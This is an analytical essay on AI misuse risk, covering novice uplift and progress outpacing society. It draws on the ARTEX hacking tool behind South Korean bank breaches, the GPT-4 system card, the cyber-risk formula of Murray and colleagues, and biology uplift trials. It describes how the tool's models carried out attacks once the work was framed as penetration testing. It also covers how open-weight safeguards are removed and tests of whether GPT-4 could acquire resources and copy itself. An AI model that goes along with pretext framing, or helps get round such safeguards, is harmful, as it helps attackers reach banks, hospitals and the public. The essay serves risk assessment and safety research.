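# Powerful AI in Unskilled Hands, and Progress Faster Than Society Can Adapt

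## What the two concerns are and where they came from

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several South Korean banks' systems and took customers' personal data. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, found that the attacker had used ARTEX, a free AI hacking tool, and widely available AI models, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026). Nobody has established how skilled the attacker was.

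People who discuss such cases usually worry about either proliferation or acceleration. Proliferation is the spread of a harmful capability to more people, including people who could not have built or used it unaided. Arguments about it tend to centre on novices, who lack training or experience in the field where the harm would occur. Acceleration is AI progress too fast for society to adapt its laws, institutions and technical defences in time. Arguments about acceleration tend to centre on frontier models, the most capable at a given time, because new abilities usually appear in them first. The security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) were concerned with acceleration when they warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". The warning appears in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI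 Is Changing That*, an essay on the website of the security writer Bruce Schneier.

A capability can spread without any advance in AI. The developer of ARTEX withdrew it from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in October 2026 after criminals had started using it, but other people already had copies. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the FBI warned on 13 November that the tool was still spreading through archived copies, altered versions and a commercial edition. More people now had the tool, but an unaltered copy picked up in November could do no more than the first users' copies unless its new owner connected it to a newer model.

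AI capabilities can also advance without spreading. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. It released the model in March 2023. Microsoft had put an early version into its Bing chatbot that February, which it confirmed on the day GPT-4 was released. But in the autumn of 2022, OpenAI had not announced the model, and few people apart from its staff, partners and invited testers knew what it could do. When OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public that November, a stronger model had already existed for about three months, and hardly anyone drafting a law or defending a network could take it into account. This gap was short, and OpenAI used it for testing. A longer gap, with a more dangerous capability, would be acceleration without proliferation.

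### Models, safeguards and harnesses

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training it on text. Much about misuse depends on who has the weights. A hosted model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, runs on the servers of its developer or another provider. Users send it requests over the internet, and the company can monitor those requests and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek in China, publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Many people still pay a hosting company to run open-weight models because the large ones need expensive hardware, but no company can withdraw a model once others have downloaded the weights.

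Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, including training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring, and checking who holds an account. OpenAI illustrated their effect by publishing replies from two versions of GPT-4 to the same requests about violence, illegal weapons and money laundering. The early version answered the requests, and the launched version declined them. OpenAI still described its measures as limited and in some cases "brittle", because determined users could find wordings that got round them.

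Most of these safeguards don't work on an open-weight model, because nobody monitors a copy on a private computer and its owner can train the refusals out of it. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, applied this point to the bank attacks in The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026). He noted that some Chinese models have weak safeguards and that anyone in the world can download and alter them, so the use of a Chinese tool is poor evidence that the attacker is Chinese. The essay on Schneier's site estimates that monitoring by the large companies will matter for "a few months at best." That estimate depends on another of the essay's claims, that cheap open models are already as good as the leading hosted ones.

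A model by itself only returns text. A harness is software that connects it to tools and lets it carry out a long task with little human direction. The model proposes a step, the harness executes it and feeds back the result, and the model proposes the next. Harnesses were already in use before GPT-4's release, when the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in stages and delegate tasks to copies of itself. The group tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself to new machines, and found it ineffective at both.

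ARTEX is software for breaking into computer networks, ostensibly so that organisations can find their own weak points (penetration testing). It contains no AI model of its own but can use Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) dates its release to July 2026, while Greig dates it to August. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the FBI's term for it, an "agentic platform", meaning software that acts over many steps without waiting for instructions. The user states a goal in ordinary words, and AI agents turn it into commands and carry them out. The FBI found DeepSeek's Flash models most often in installations that attackers controlled. These models were cheap and capable enough, and they showed no resistance when the user presented the work as penetration testing.

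The FBI judges that the tool lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. It is assessing what the software makes possible, not counting the novices who have succeeded with it, which would be much harder.

### Earlier versions of the two ideas

The forerunner of today's novice attacker was the "script kiddie", a name hackers of the 1990s used to mock people who broke into computers with programs that others had written and that they themselves did not understand. In 1998, seven skilled hackers from the group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, a claim that *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* describes as partly true and partly bravado. Script kiddies could do far less, but there were more of them, and their number grew as the ready-made tools improved. The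 essay argues that computers have separated skill from ability, which used to be the same thing.

The essay also makes a moral argument that hardly any doctors poison people and hardly any engineers bring down bridges, though any of them could, because the long training that gives them the knowledge also gives them a professional code. Someone who gets the knowledge from an AI model skips both the training and the code. The essay offers no evidence for this explanation. Perhaps few people want to kill strangers, whatever their education. In that case, the training matters more as an obstacle than as a way of teaching morals, and the question about proliferation is how many of the few who do want to kill would now be able to.

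In 2018 Miles Brundage and colleagues applied the same line of thought to AI in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that if an AI system does work that once took human labour and expertise, more people can mount attacks, each can mount more of them, and victims who were not worth the effort become worth it. They also expected new kinds of attack, and attacks that were better aimed and harder to trace. These were forecasts, made when the public record contained little more than demonstrations by researchers.

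In 2019 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, proposed an extreme version of the idea, which he called the vulnerable world hypothesis. According to his definition, reproduced in the forum post *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He means a world much like the present one, in which states can seldom stop a crime before it happens, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would welcome mass destruction. In his best-known thought experiment, "easy nukes", he imagines that physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from common materials. The knowledge could not have stayed secret for long, and a tiny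 fraction of the population would have been enough to destroy cities.

The danger in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario comes purely from proliferation, and it would be just as deadly if the discovery had come slowly. Pace matters to his argument only because the world has to change before the invention arrives, and a faster arrival leaves less time. The change he has in mind is much stronger preventive policing and global governance, which would bring dangers of its own, including ubiquitous surveillance. The hypothesis doesn't show that AI is an invention of this sort, but it gives a reason to check whether it is.

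The worry about acceleration is older. William Ogburn, an American sociologist, introduced the term "cultural lag" in 1922. He argued that machines and other material things change first, that the laws and customs governing their use catch up later, and that people are harmed in the meantime. His main example was industrial accidents. By about 1870, machinery in American factories was maiming large numbers of workers, but liability law was still suited to small workshops, and injured workers seldom received compensation. The states passed workers' compensation laws only around 1910.

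Scholars of technology law took up a similar idea in the 2000s and named it the "pacing problem", which Gary Marchant and colleagues used as the subtitle of a 2011 book. On this view, legislatures and courts work at a fairly constant speed while technology changes faster and faster, so a rule may describe a product that no longer exists by the time it takes effect. Ogburn's lag closed after about forty years, and the harm, though terrible, was of the same kind throughout, but AI may not follow that pattern. If technology keeps gaining speed, the law may still be catching up with one technology when the next two are already in use.

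### Two headings in the GPT-4 system card

A system card describes the risks a developer tested a model for and the results. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 lists twelve areas of risk, including "Proliferation of Conventional and Unconventional Weapons" and "Acceleration", which OpenAI discussed separately.

OpenAI used "proliferation" in the arms-control sense, adopting NATO's definition, which covers attempts by states or anyone else to obtain nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons. It covered cyberattacks separately, although the spread of hacking ability is also proliferation in the broader sense. Outside experts researched a set of questions using both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. They finished sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, without losing accuracy. The facts were already public, but GPT-4 helped by finding obscure ones and explaining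 them in a way non-experts could follow, so OpenAI concluded that the information would be most useful to people without formal scientific training.

Later research uses two terms that fit this comparison. Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with an AI model compared with the same person using other available tools. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what search engines, textbooks and existing tools already make possible. The exercise was a loose measurement of both. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do*, notes that nobody rigorously compared the speed of the two methods. He interviewed one of the testers, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had spent about ten hours with the model, mostly in a version without safety training. She looked for anything that made it much more dangerous than Google and was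 not alarmed by what she found. John Burden, a Cambridge researcher, doubted that research was the main obstacle to weapons of mass destruction.

OpenAI itself conceded part of this, writing that information is only one ingredient of a weapon and that the materials and equipment are often hard to get. GPT-4's answers were also frequently vague, impractical or wrong, especially the longer ones. Burden and Ian Stewart, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, worried less about the model as released than about what might follow. Burden told Gaulkin that if the version without safeguards became public, "all bets are off", since others could train it further on dangerous material. Stewart expected other developers to build models that never had such safeguards.

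OpenAI used "acceleration" to mean racing between AI developers, a narrower concern than progress that outruns society's adjustment. It feared that releasing GPT-4 would make competitors hurry, which would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring more powerful systems sooner. The company gave this fear as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch, and it asked forecasters how the timing and manner of the release would affect racing. The fear predated GPT-4, as OpenAI had already promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

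Racing is one cause of acceleration, but either can happen without the other. A developer with no rival could still move faster than any legislature, and two developers could race hard to build a product for which hospitals, courts and network defenders were well prepared. OpenAI came closer to the wider meaning of acceleration in its discussion of economic impacts, where it thought it plausible that AI would speed up technological development in general, and the development of better AI in particular.

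### Misuse and misunderstanding

An unskilled person with a powerful tool can do damage on purpose or by accident. Whoever broke into the South Korean banks wanted the data, but someone using ARTEX could also do harm without meaning to. According to The Business Times, the tool's GitHub page described it as intended for personal learning, code research and local technical checks, and included an instruction not to try it on live systems. A student trying to follow that instruction could type in the wrong target, break into a stranger's network and find out only when the owner complained.

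OpenAI wrote about accidents of this general kind under the heading "Overreliance". Users may trust a model too much, and they have trouble noticing its mistakes in areas where they lack expertise. The company expected this to get worse as models improve, because the remaining errors are harder to spot and people stop looking for them. Refusal training does little to prevent these accidents, since the requests don't look harmful. OpenAI relied on documentation and on teaching the model to hedge, but then found signs in early studies that hedging could backfire by making users trust the model because it sounded careful.

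Malicious novices have the same weakness. The wrong answers GPT-4 gave the weapons experts often looked persuasive, but the experts had the training to spot the errors. A novice asking the same questions would probably have believed the answers and wasted time and materials on them. So in 2023, novices' ignorance still gave some protection against them, even though they were the people the model was most likely to help.

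## How AI help can take the place of skill

A novice who can't tell a good answer from a bad one lacks one requirement for a serious attack, but there are others. *Anthrax revisited*, a study of how terrorists might develop a biological weapon, lists a motive, an intention, material resources, access to information, and both explicit and tacit knowledge. For AI, a shorter list is enough: intent, knowledge, practical skill, materials and time. Somebody who breaks into a hospital's network must want to do it, know roughly how break-ins work, cope when something goes wrong, have a computer and some money, and spend days or weeks on it.

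A model that only gives advice can supply much of the knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), novices can find and understand information about biological and chemical weapons faster with a model than with internet searches alone. Experts who tried GPT-4 on weapons questions found that its advice also saved them some time. Advice can tell people which materials they need, but they still have to obtain them.

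Harnesses make the most difference where the whole job happens on computers. Much of a hacker's practical skill lies in choosing a command, reading the result and choosing the next one. A model in a harness can do that itself, overnight and against several targets at once, which is how ARTEX works. A harness therefore supplies time and practical skill that advice can't. Sometimes it supplies materials too, since a password stolen from one network may open another. In a laboratory, the user still has to do the physical work unless the model controls the equipment or pays someone else to do it. In either case, the user normally has to supply the intent.

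### The know-how that instructions leave out

Practical skill is hard to pass on because much of it is tacit, meaning that people can't readily write it down and share it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and *The cultural transmission of tacit knowledge* finds examples in sport, architecture, medicine and science. A bread recipe, for instance, tells the cook to knead the dough until it is elastic. A baker can feel when that is, but a beginner stops too early, gets a dense loaf and doesn't know which step went wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) counts expertise and tacit knowledge among the most important historical barriers to biological weapons.

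In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Sandbrink suggested that AI assistants might lower parts of this barrier. They would help little with muscle memory, such as how to handle a pipette, but could help more with problems that require knowledge from several specialities and with the small adjustments to a procedure that laboratory workers could describe but seldom write down. Similarly, the beginner could photograph her dough and ask what was wrong with it.

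Researchers have since found signs that models pick up such know-how. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), which is about helping organisations pass on staff knowledge, reports that models can infer tacit knowledge from experts' behaviour and turn it into steps for novices. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* cites a test of virology know-how on which several frontier models beat human virologists. That test measures how well models answer questions, and a novice would still have to describe a failed experiment accurately enough for the model to diagnose it, then do the next one better.

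In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, worries most about this kind of exchange. He compares it to technical support, in which an expert talks a customer through a repair the customer doesn't understand, but it would last weeks or months. He thinks a search engine was never an adequate substitute, because some key steps and much of the practical know-how can't be found by searching.

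People were predicting that biology would soon need less tacit knowledge before chatbots existed. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* quotes an article that called synthetic biology, a field that tries to make living things easier to engineer, a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* examines the fear that the field would "de-skill" biology and open it to malicious amateurs, and identifies five "myths" in how people discuss it. This history is a reason to be cautious about the same prediction about AI. But an AI model differs from better tools for biologists because it can answer a beginner's questions.

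### Skill and malice

When fewer attacks require skill, the restraint of skilled people protects everyone else less. *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* attributes this restraint to professional ethics and adds that people who have the ability to attack without the skill are often outsiders whom no professional community can hold to its norms. Amodei reaches a similar conclusion without relying on ethics. He suspects that ability and motive are negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the discipline to become a virologist. A good enough model would give him a virologist's ability without changing his motive.

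Amodei names several exceptions: Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years while sending bombs; Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001; and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. He also concedes that many terrorists are fairly well educated. He explains that if an attack takes great ability, those who succeed will have it, even if most people who would like to attack do not. This accounts for difficult attacks, but not for educated people who carry out crude ones. The more such people there are, the weaker the correlation he relies on.

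A calculation with invented numbers shows how much protection is at stake. Suppose that there are 5 billion adults, that one in a million wants to commit a certain atrocity, and that one in 10,000 has the skill. Then:

people with intent = 5,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 5,000

people with intent and skill = 5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5

An expected number of 0.5 means roughly a 40% chance that at least one such person exists. If AI raises the skilled share to 1 in 100, the expected number becomes 50, and at least one such person is practically certain to exist.

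The calculation assumes that intent and skill are independent, so that people with the intent are as likely as anyone else to have the skill. If Amodei is right, they are less likely. Suppose only 1 in 100,000 of them had it before AI. Then the expected number started at 0.05, and if a model brings them up to 1 in 100 like everyone else, it rises to 50, a thousandfold increase instead of a hundredfold one. If people with the intent seek out the skill, so that 1 in 1,000 already had it, the number started at 5 and the increase is only tenfold. In every case, the result depends on how many of those 5,000 people become capable, and a model that helps many adults might help these people much less.

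That could happen if people who lack skill also lack persistence, money or the ability to plan. Anyone who has learned virology has already shown persistence, so some of the protection that seems to come from the difficulty of the science may be due to the years it takes to learn. Amodei calls a version of this the best objection to his argument and says he has rarely heard anyone make it. Even with a model's help, making a biological weapon might take months, and most disturbed people may not have the patience. The weapon might also infect its maker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent men.

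He replies that this is "very flimsy protection". Motives change, ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers put great time and effort into an attack, and a rare motive has to occur only once. The numbers partly support him. If only one in ten of the 50 newly capable people would finish a months-long project, 5 remain, which is still ten times the original 0.5. Lack of persistence would cancel the increase only if it stopped 99 out of 100.

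Of the other two obstacles, poor planning is easier for a model to remove, because models write plans well. Money is harder to supply, but some groups already have it. Aum Shinrikyo had persistence, money and malice without enough skill. The cult tried to produce anthrax and Ebola, and one of its members, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology at Kyoto University. According to Amodei, even Endo lacked the expertise and resources to succeed. A small, determined group with funds and a gap in its expertise would probably get more out of a model than the loner would. Such groups are far rarer than angry individuals, so the 5,000 in the calculation may be the wrong population to count.

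The number of people who want to carry out an attack may also change. Amodei observes that murderers seem to copy one another. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings in later decades, and he sees no technological change behind the shift. So people may leave an available method unused for years, and one well-publicised biological attack could inspire imitators.

### Chains of steps

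Most serious attacks consist of several steps, and a failure at any of them can end the attempt. Suppose an attack has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3%. If an AI model raises the chance to 90% on three of the steps, the overall chance becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 18%. Substantial help with three of the steps therefore makes the novice almost six times as likely to succeed.

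If one of the unaided steps has a 5% chance of success instead of 50%, the total chance can't exceed 5%, however good the help with the other four. With the same help as before, the total rises from about 0.3% to 1.8%. The bottleneck may well be a step that advice helps least, such as getting the materials or doing delicate work by hand, and a test that covers only the steps models are good at will miss it.

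Multiplying the chances like this assumes that they are independent, which is not quite true because people differ so much. If half of all novices could manage every step and the other half none, the success rate would be 50% at each step and also 50% for the whole chain, rather than the 3% that multiplying gives. Real novices fall somewhere between these two cases. A few careful ones have much better odds than the average, and an attacker who has completed one difficult step is more likely to complete the next.

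The 5% ceiling also applies to a single attempt. Someone who can try that step 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. In computing, another try may cost next to nothing. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes criminals whose AI tool failed nine times out of ten, but who paid only $4.17 per target, or about $50 per success. In a laboratory, every failure uses up materials and perhaps weeks of work, and gives the experimenter another chance to be caught or infected. A bottleneck therefore protects better against biological attacks than against hacking, unless a model can find a route that avoids the difficult step.

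### More attackers, more attacks, worse attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put the pieces together in a formula for the expected damage from one kind of cyberattack in a year:

expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

AI can raise any of the four factors, and because they multiply, doubling each would make the damage 16 times as great. Arguments about novices are mostly about the first factor, the number of attackers. But AI can also let existing attackers make more attempts, succeed more often, or reach richer and better defended victims.

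According to Sanabria, in 2016 two hackers, Vasile Mereacre and Brandon Glover, hired a programmer to write a script that tested leaked login details and picked out those that opened private code repositories on GitHub. The script gave them more than 100,000 working credentials. They ranked the organisations these belonged to by website popularity and found the taxi company Uber at the top. Besides Uber's, they used only one other set of credentials before their arrest, so more than 99.99% went unused.

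Mereacre later testified at the trial of Uber's former security chief that the pair had no particular company in mind when they began, and that they modelled the break-in on others they had read about in online forums (Dissent, 2022, *Vasile Mereacre testifies against former Uber security chief in criminal trial*). They demanded a six-figure sum from Uber, and Courthouse News reports that the company's security staff stalled them by email throughout November 2016. The slow part was therefore the extortion, which they carried out one victim at a time. With a harness to do the searching and much of the correspondence, the same two men might have extorted more of the companies on the list.

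The case also casts doubt on the idea that skill was ever a firm barrier. Mereacre and Glover paid someone to write the crucial script. Criminals with money could already buy skill, and for them a model is a cheaper substitute for a programmer and is always available. The change is larger for a person with no money and no criminal contacts.

Murray and colleagues tried to estimate all four factors for nine kinds of cyberattack, starting from a baseline of little or no AI. They mapped AI systems' scores on two hacking benchmarks to changes in each factor, using the judgement of nine human experts for one scenario and estimates from language models simulating experts for the rest. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the expected damage. No single factor accounted for most of the rise, and AI didn't consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones.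 That last result counts against the view that the danger comes mainly from novices, but it is weak evidence. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

### Measuring the difference a model makes

Researchers can express uplift as a difference or as a ratio. In the chain of five steps, the model raised the chance of success from 3% to 18%, a difference of 15 percentage points and a ratio of about 6. In the chain with the 5% bottleneck, the ratio was also about 6, but the difference was only 1.5 points. Over 1,000 attempts, the first model would add about 150 successes and the second about 15. A report of a sixfold uplift is therefore of little use to a government unless it also gives the starting chance. Amodei, for instance, writes that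 in Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements its models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Doubling would add 1 percentage point to a 1% chance of success, but 30 points to a 30% chance.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio because researchers can compare it across tasks that they score in different ways. They define it as:

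U = performance of the person with AI ÷ performance of the person without AI

If the person can do nothing without the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model has turned a harmless person into a threat, and they recommend the closest scrutiny. But an unaided success rate of zero may only mean that the study was small. If none of 20 unaided novices completes a task, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, and one success among 20 aided novices would then be no evidence of uplift.

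They ask for at least three conditions in a study: people working with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The difference between the first and third is the uplift. The AI-only condition shows whether the person contributed anything. If the model does just as well by itself, the user's lack of skill is no longer an obstacle, and studies of novices will soon in effect be testing the model. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they use harmless stand-in tasks, and they need evidence that success at these tasks predicts success at making a weapon.

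Vaccaro and colleagues want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They give a ratio of 5 as an example of such an effect. A study designed to detect that ratio could easily miss a doubling or tripling, and an effect of that size was enough for Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections.

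How much a model appears to help also depends on who uses it. An expert with a 90% chance of success at each of the five steps completes the chain 59% of the time. If a model raises three of those steps to 99%, the expert completes it 79% of the time. The model therefore helps the novice far more when measured as a ratio (6 against the expert's 1.3), but helps the expert slightly more when measured in percentage points (20 against the novice's 15).

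Marginal risk also depends on a comparison, but between tools rather than people. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that people should judge open-weight models by their marginal risk. This reasoning is sound within limits. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a model that merely repeats cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, but it criticizes most evaluations because they still don't compare models systematically with such baselines.

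How much risk a new model appears to add depends on what it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Suppose each of ten successive models raises a novice's chance of success by a fifth over its predecessor. Together they raise the chance from 3% to about 19%, but each model adds only a small risk when compared with the one before it.

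Some companies also compare themselves with their competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks did so in some form in October 2025. A company might weaken its safeguards if a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones, arguing that this would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also doubt that the added risk would be small, because a company can seldom be sure what a rival's model can do or how well the rival protects it, some harms grow with the number of users, and two models together may be more useful to an attacker than either alone.

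Comparing a new model's risk with that of earlier models is riskiest when the models are open-weight. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to make each new open release depend on a comparison with the last one. A company can withdraw a hosted model it has misjudged, which lowers the baseline again, but after a mistaken open release the baseline stays raised and the next model will look safer by comparison.

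## What trials with novices in biology have found

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps novices in biology. Researchers randomly split the novices in half and let everyone use the internet, but give only one half the model. The other half is the control group. If people chose their own group, keen AI users would choose the one with the model, and they might differ from the rest in patience or schooling. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly if the groups are large enough.

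Before the volunteers start their harmless stand-in tasks, the researchers choose the main result they will use to judge the trial, called the primary endpoint. The more careful researchers also register it publicly. If researchers measured twenty outcomes and chose the main one afterwards, they would probably find one that looked impressive by luck.

These studies define "novice" differently. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) admitted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and half of their participants came from biological fields. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested a model for Amazon. Their biology participants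 needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. Neither group closely resembles Amodei's disturbed loner, and such people would be hard to recruit.

The studies from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. At MIT, non-scientists got chatbots to provide worrying information in a classroom exercise that had no control group. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had 15 teams plan attacks on paper, some with the models available in summer 2023 and some without. Gupta and colleagues report that the plans did not differ significantly in viability. OpenAI compared biologists and students with and without GPT-4 and found small gains among those who used it, which could have been due to chance.

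### Questions answered on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested 57 novices without any laboratory work. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long computing task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

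The tasks came from eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Across all of them, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The study describes this as "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Odds of 5 to 95 rose to about 17 to 83, which is roughly four times as high, while accuracy itself rose about 3.4 times. Results differed a great deal between tests:

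| Test | Internet only | With AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| One computing task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 17% | 78% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58% | 53% | – |

AI improved novices' results on the pathogen test about fourfold, and they did better than experts who had only the internet. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison is unfair to them if the novices took longer. On a test of molecular biology, experts outscored novices with AI, 33% to 25%.

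AI made no clear difference on Long-Form Virology, where the researchers had given everyone the published paper the task depended on. They suspect that AI would have helped most with finding the right source, which participants no longer had to do. That is plausible, but the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this test is weak evidence.

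On several tests, the best model working alone scored higher than novices with AI. In molecular biology, the model scored 49% and the novices 25%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone 21%. That exception may not be real, because a few participants had found questions from the test posted online and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

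The participants were also far too confident. When they said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45% on average with AI and 35% without it.

Safeguards seem to have hindered few people. In their written comments, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting around them. The study concludes that safeguards "hardly even mitigate" such use, which is stronger than the evidence allows. Participants who didn't mention refusals didn't necessarily defeat a safeguard, and an exam question about a virus may not look like a request for help with a weapon. Sending models a fixed set of dangerous requests is a more direct test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes such a test of a 2026 OpenAI model, which refused 66% of the high-risk biology prompts and answered the rest. The best models refuse more than 90%.

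Amazon's much larger study also used only written work, but it found no material uplift in biology. Gupta and colleagues got usable results from 527 participants, 139 of them in biology, who wrote plans for attacks in invented scenarios using either a search engine or an unreleased frontier model. Some wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which the model had influenced. They rated the instruction as expert-level in 19% of the model-assisted biology plans.

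Amazon set a strict rule for when uplift counted as material. On at least one measure, the improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. The researchers also corrected for the number of comparisons with a method that Vaccaro and colleagues warn can cause real risks to be missed. The model still met the rule for radiological weapons. Amazon then trained it further, updated its filters and reported that a repeat test no longer showed the problem.

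### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, late 2025) reported a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

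If AI made no difference, a split at least that favourable to the AI group would still turn up about a quarter of the time. Participants could try again, and experts nudged those who got stuck. Four of the five with AI eventually succeeded. The paper's figures for the control group are inconsistent, implying that either two or three of the five succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues don't claim to have measured the size of the effect. They argue that people vary too much for formal significance tests to make sense in such studies, and that researchers should instead record in detail where each person gets stuck. Vaccaro and colleagues instead want trials large enough to leave little doubt.

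Hong and colleagues have come closest to running such a trial. Active Site, the research group that ran their trial, describes it in the summary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology* as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial in the field. From June to August 2025, 153 novices came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

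Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, were switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. Two couriers collected coded samples and mixed those from both groups so that the staff who judged them could not tell who had used AI.

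The primary outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the harmless virus. Four participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). More of those with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though Hong and colleagues could not rule out chance. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. Those with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

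Only nine of the 153 participants finished. If three more people with AI had finished, their group would have led by seven to five. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

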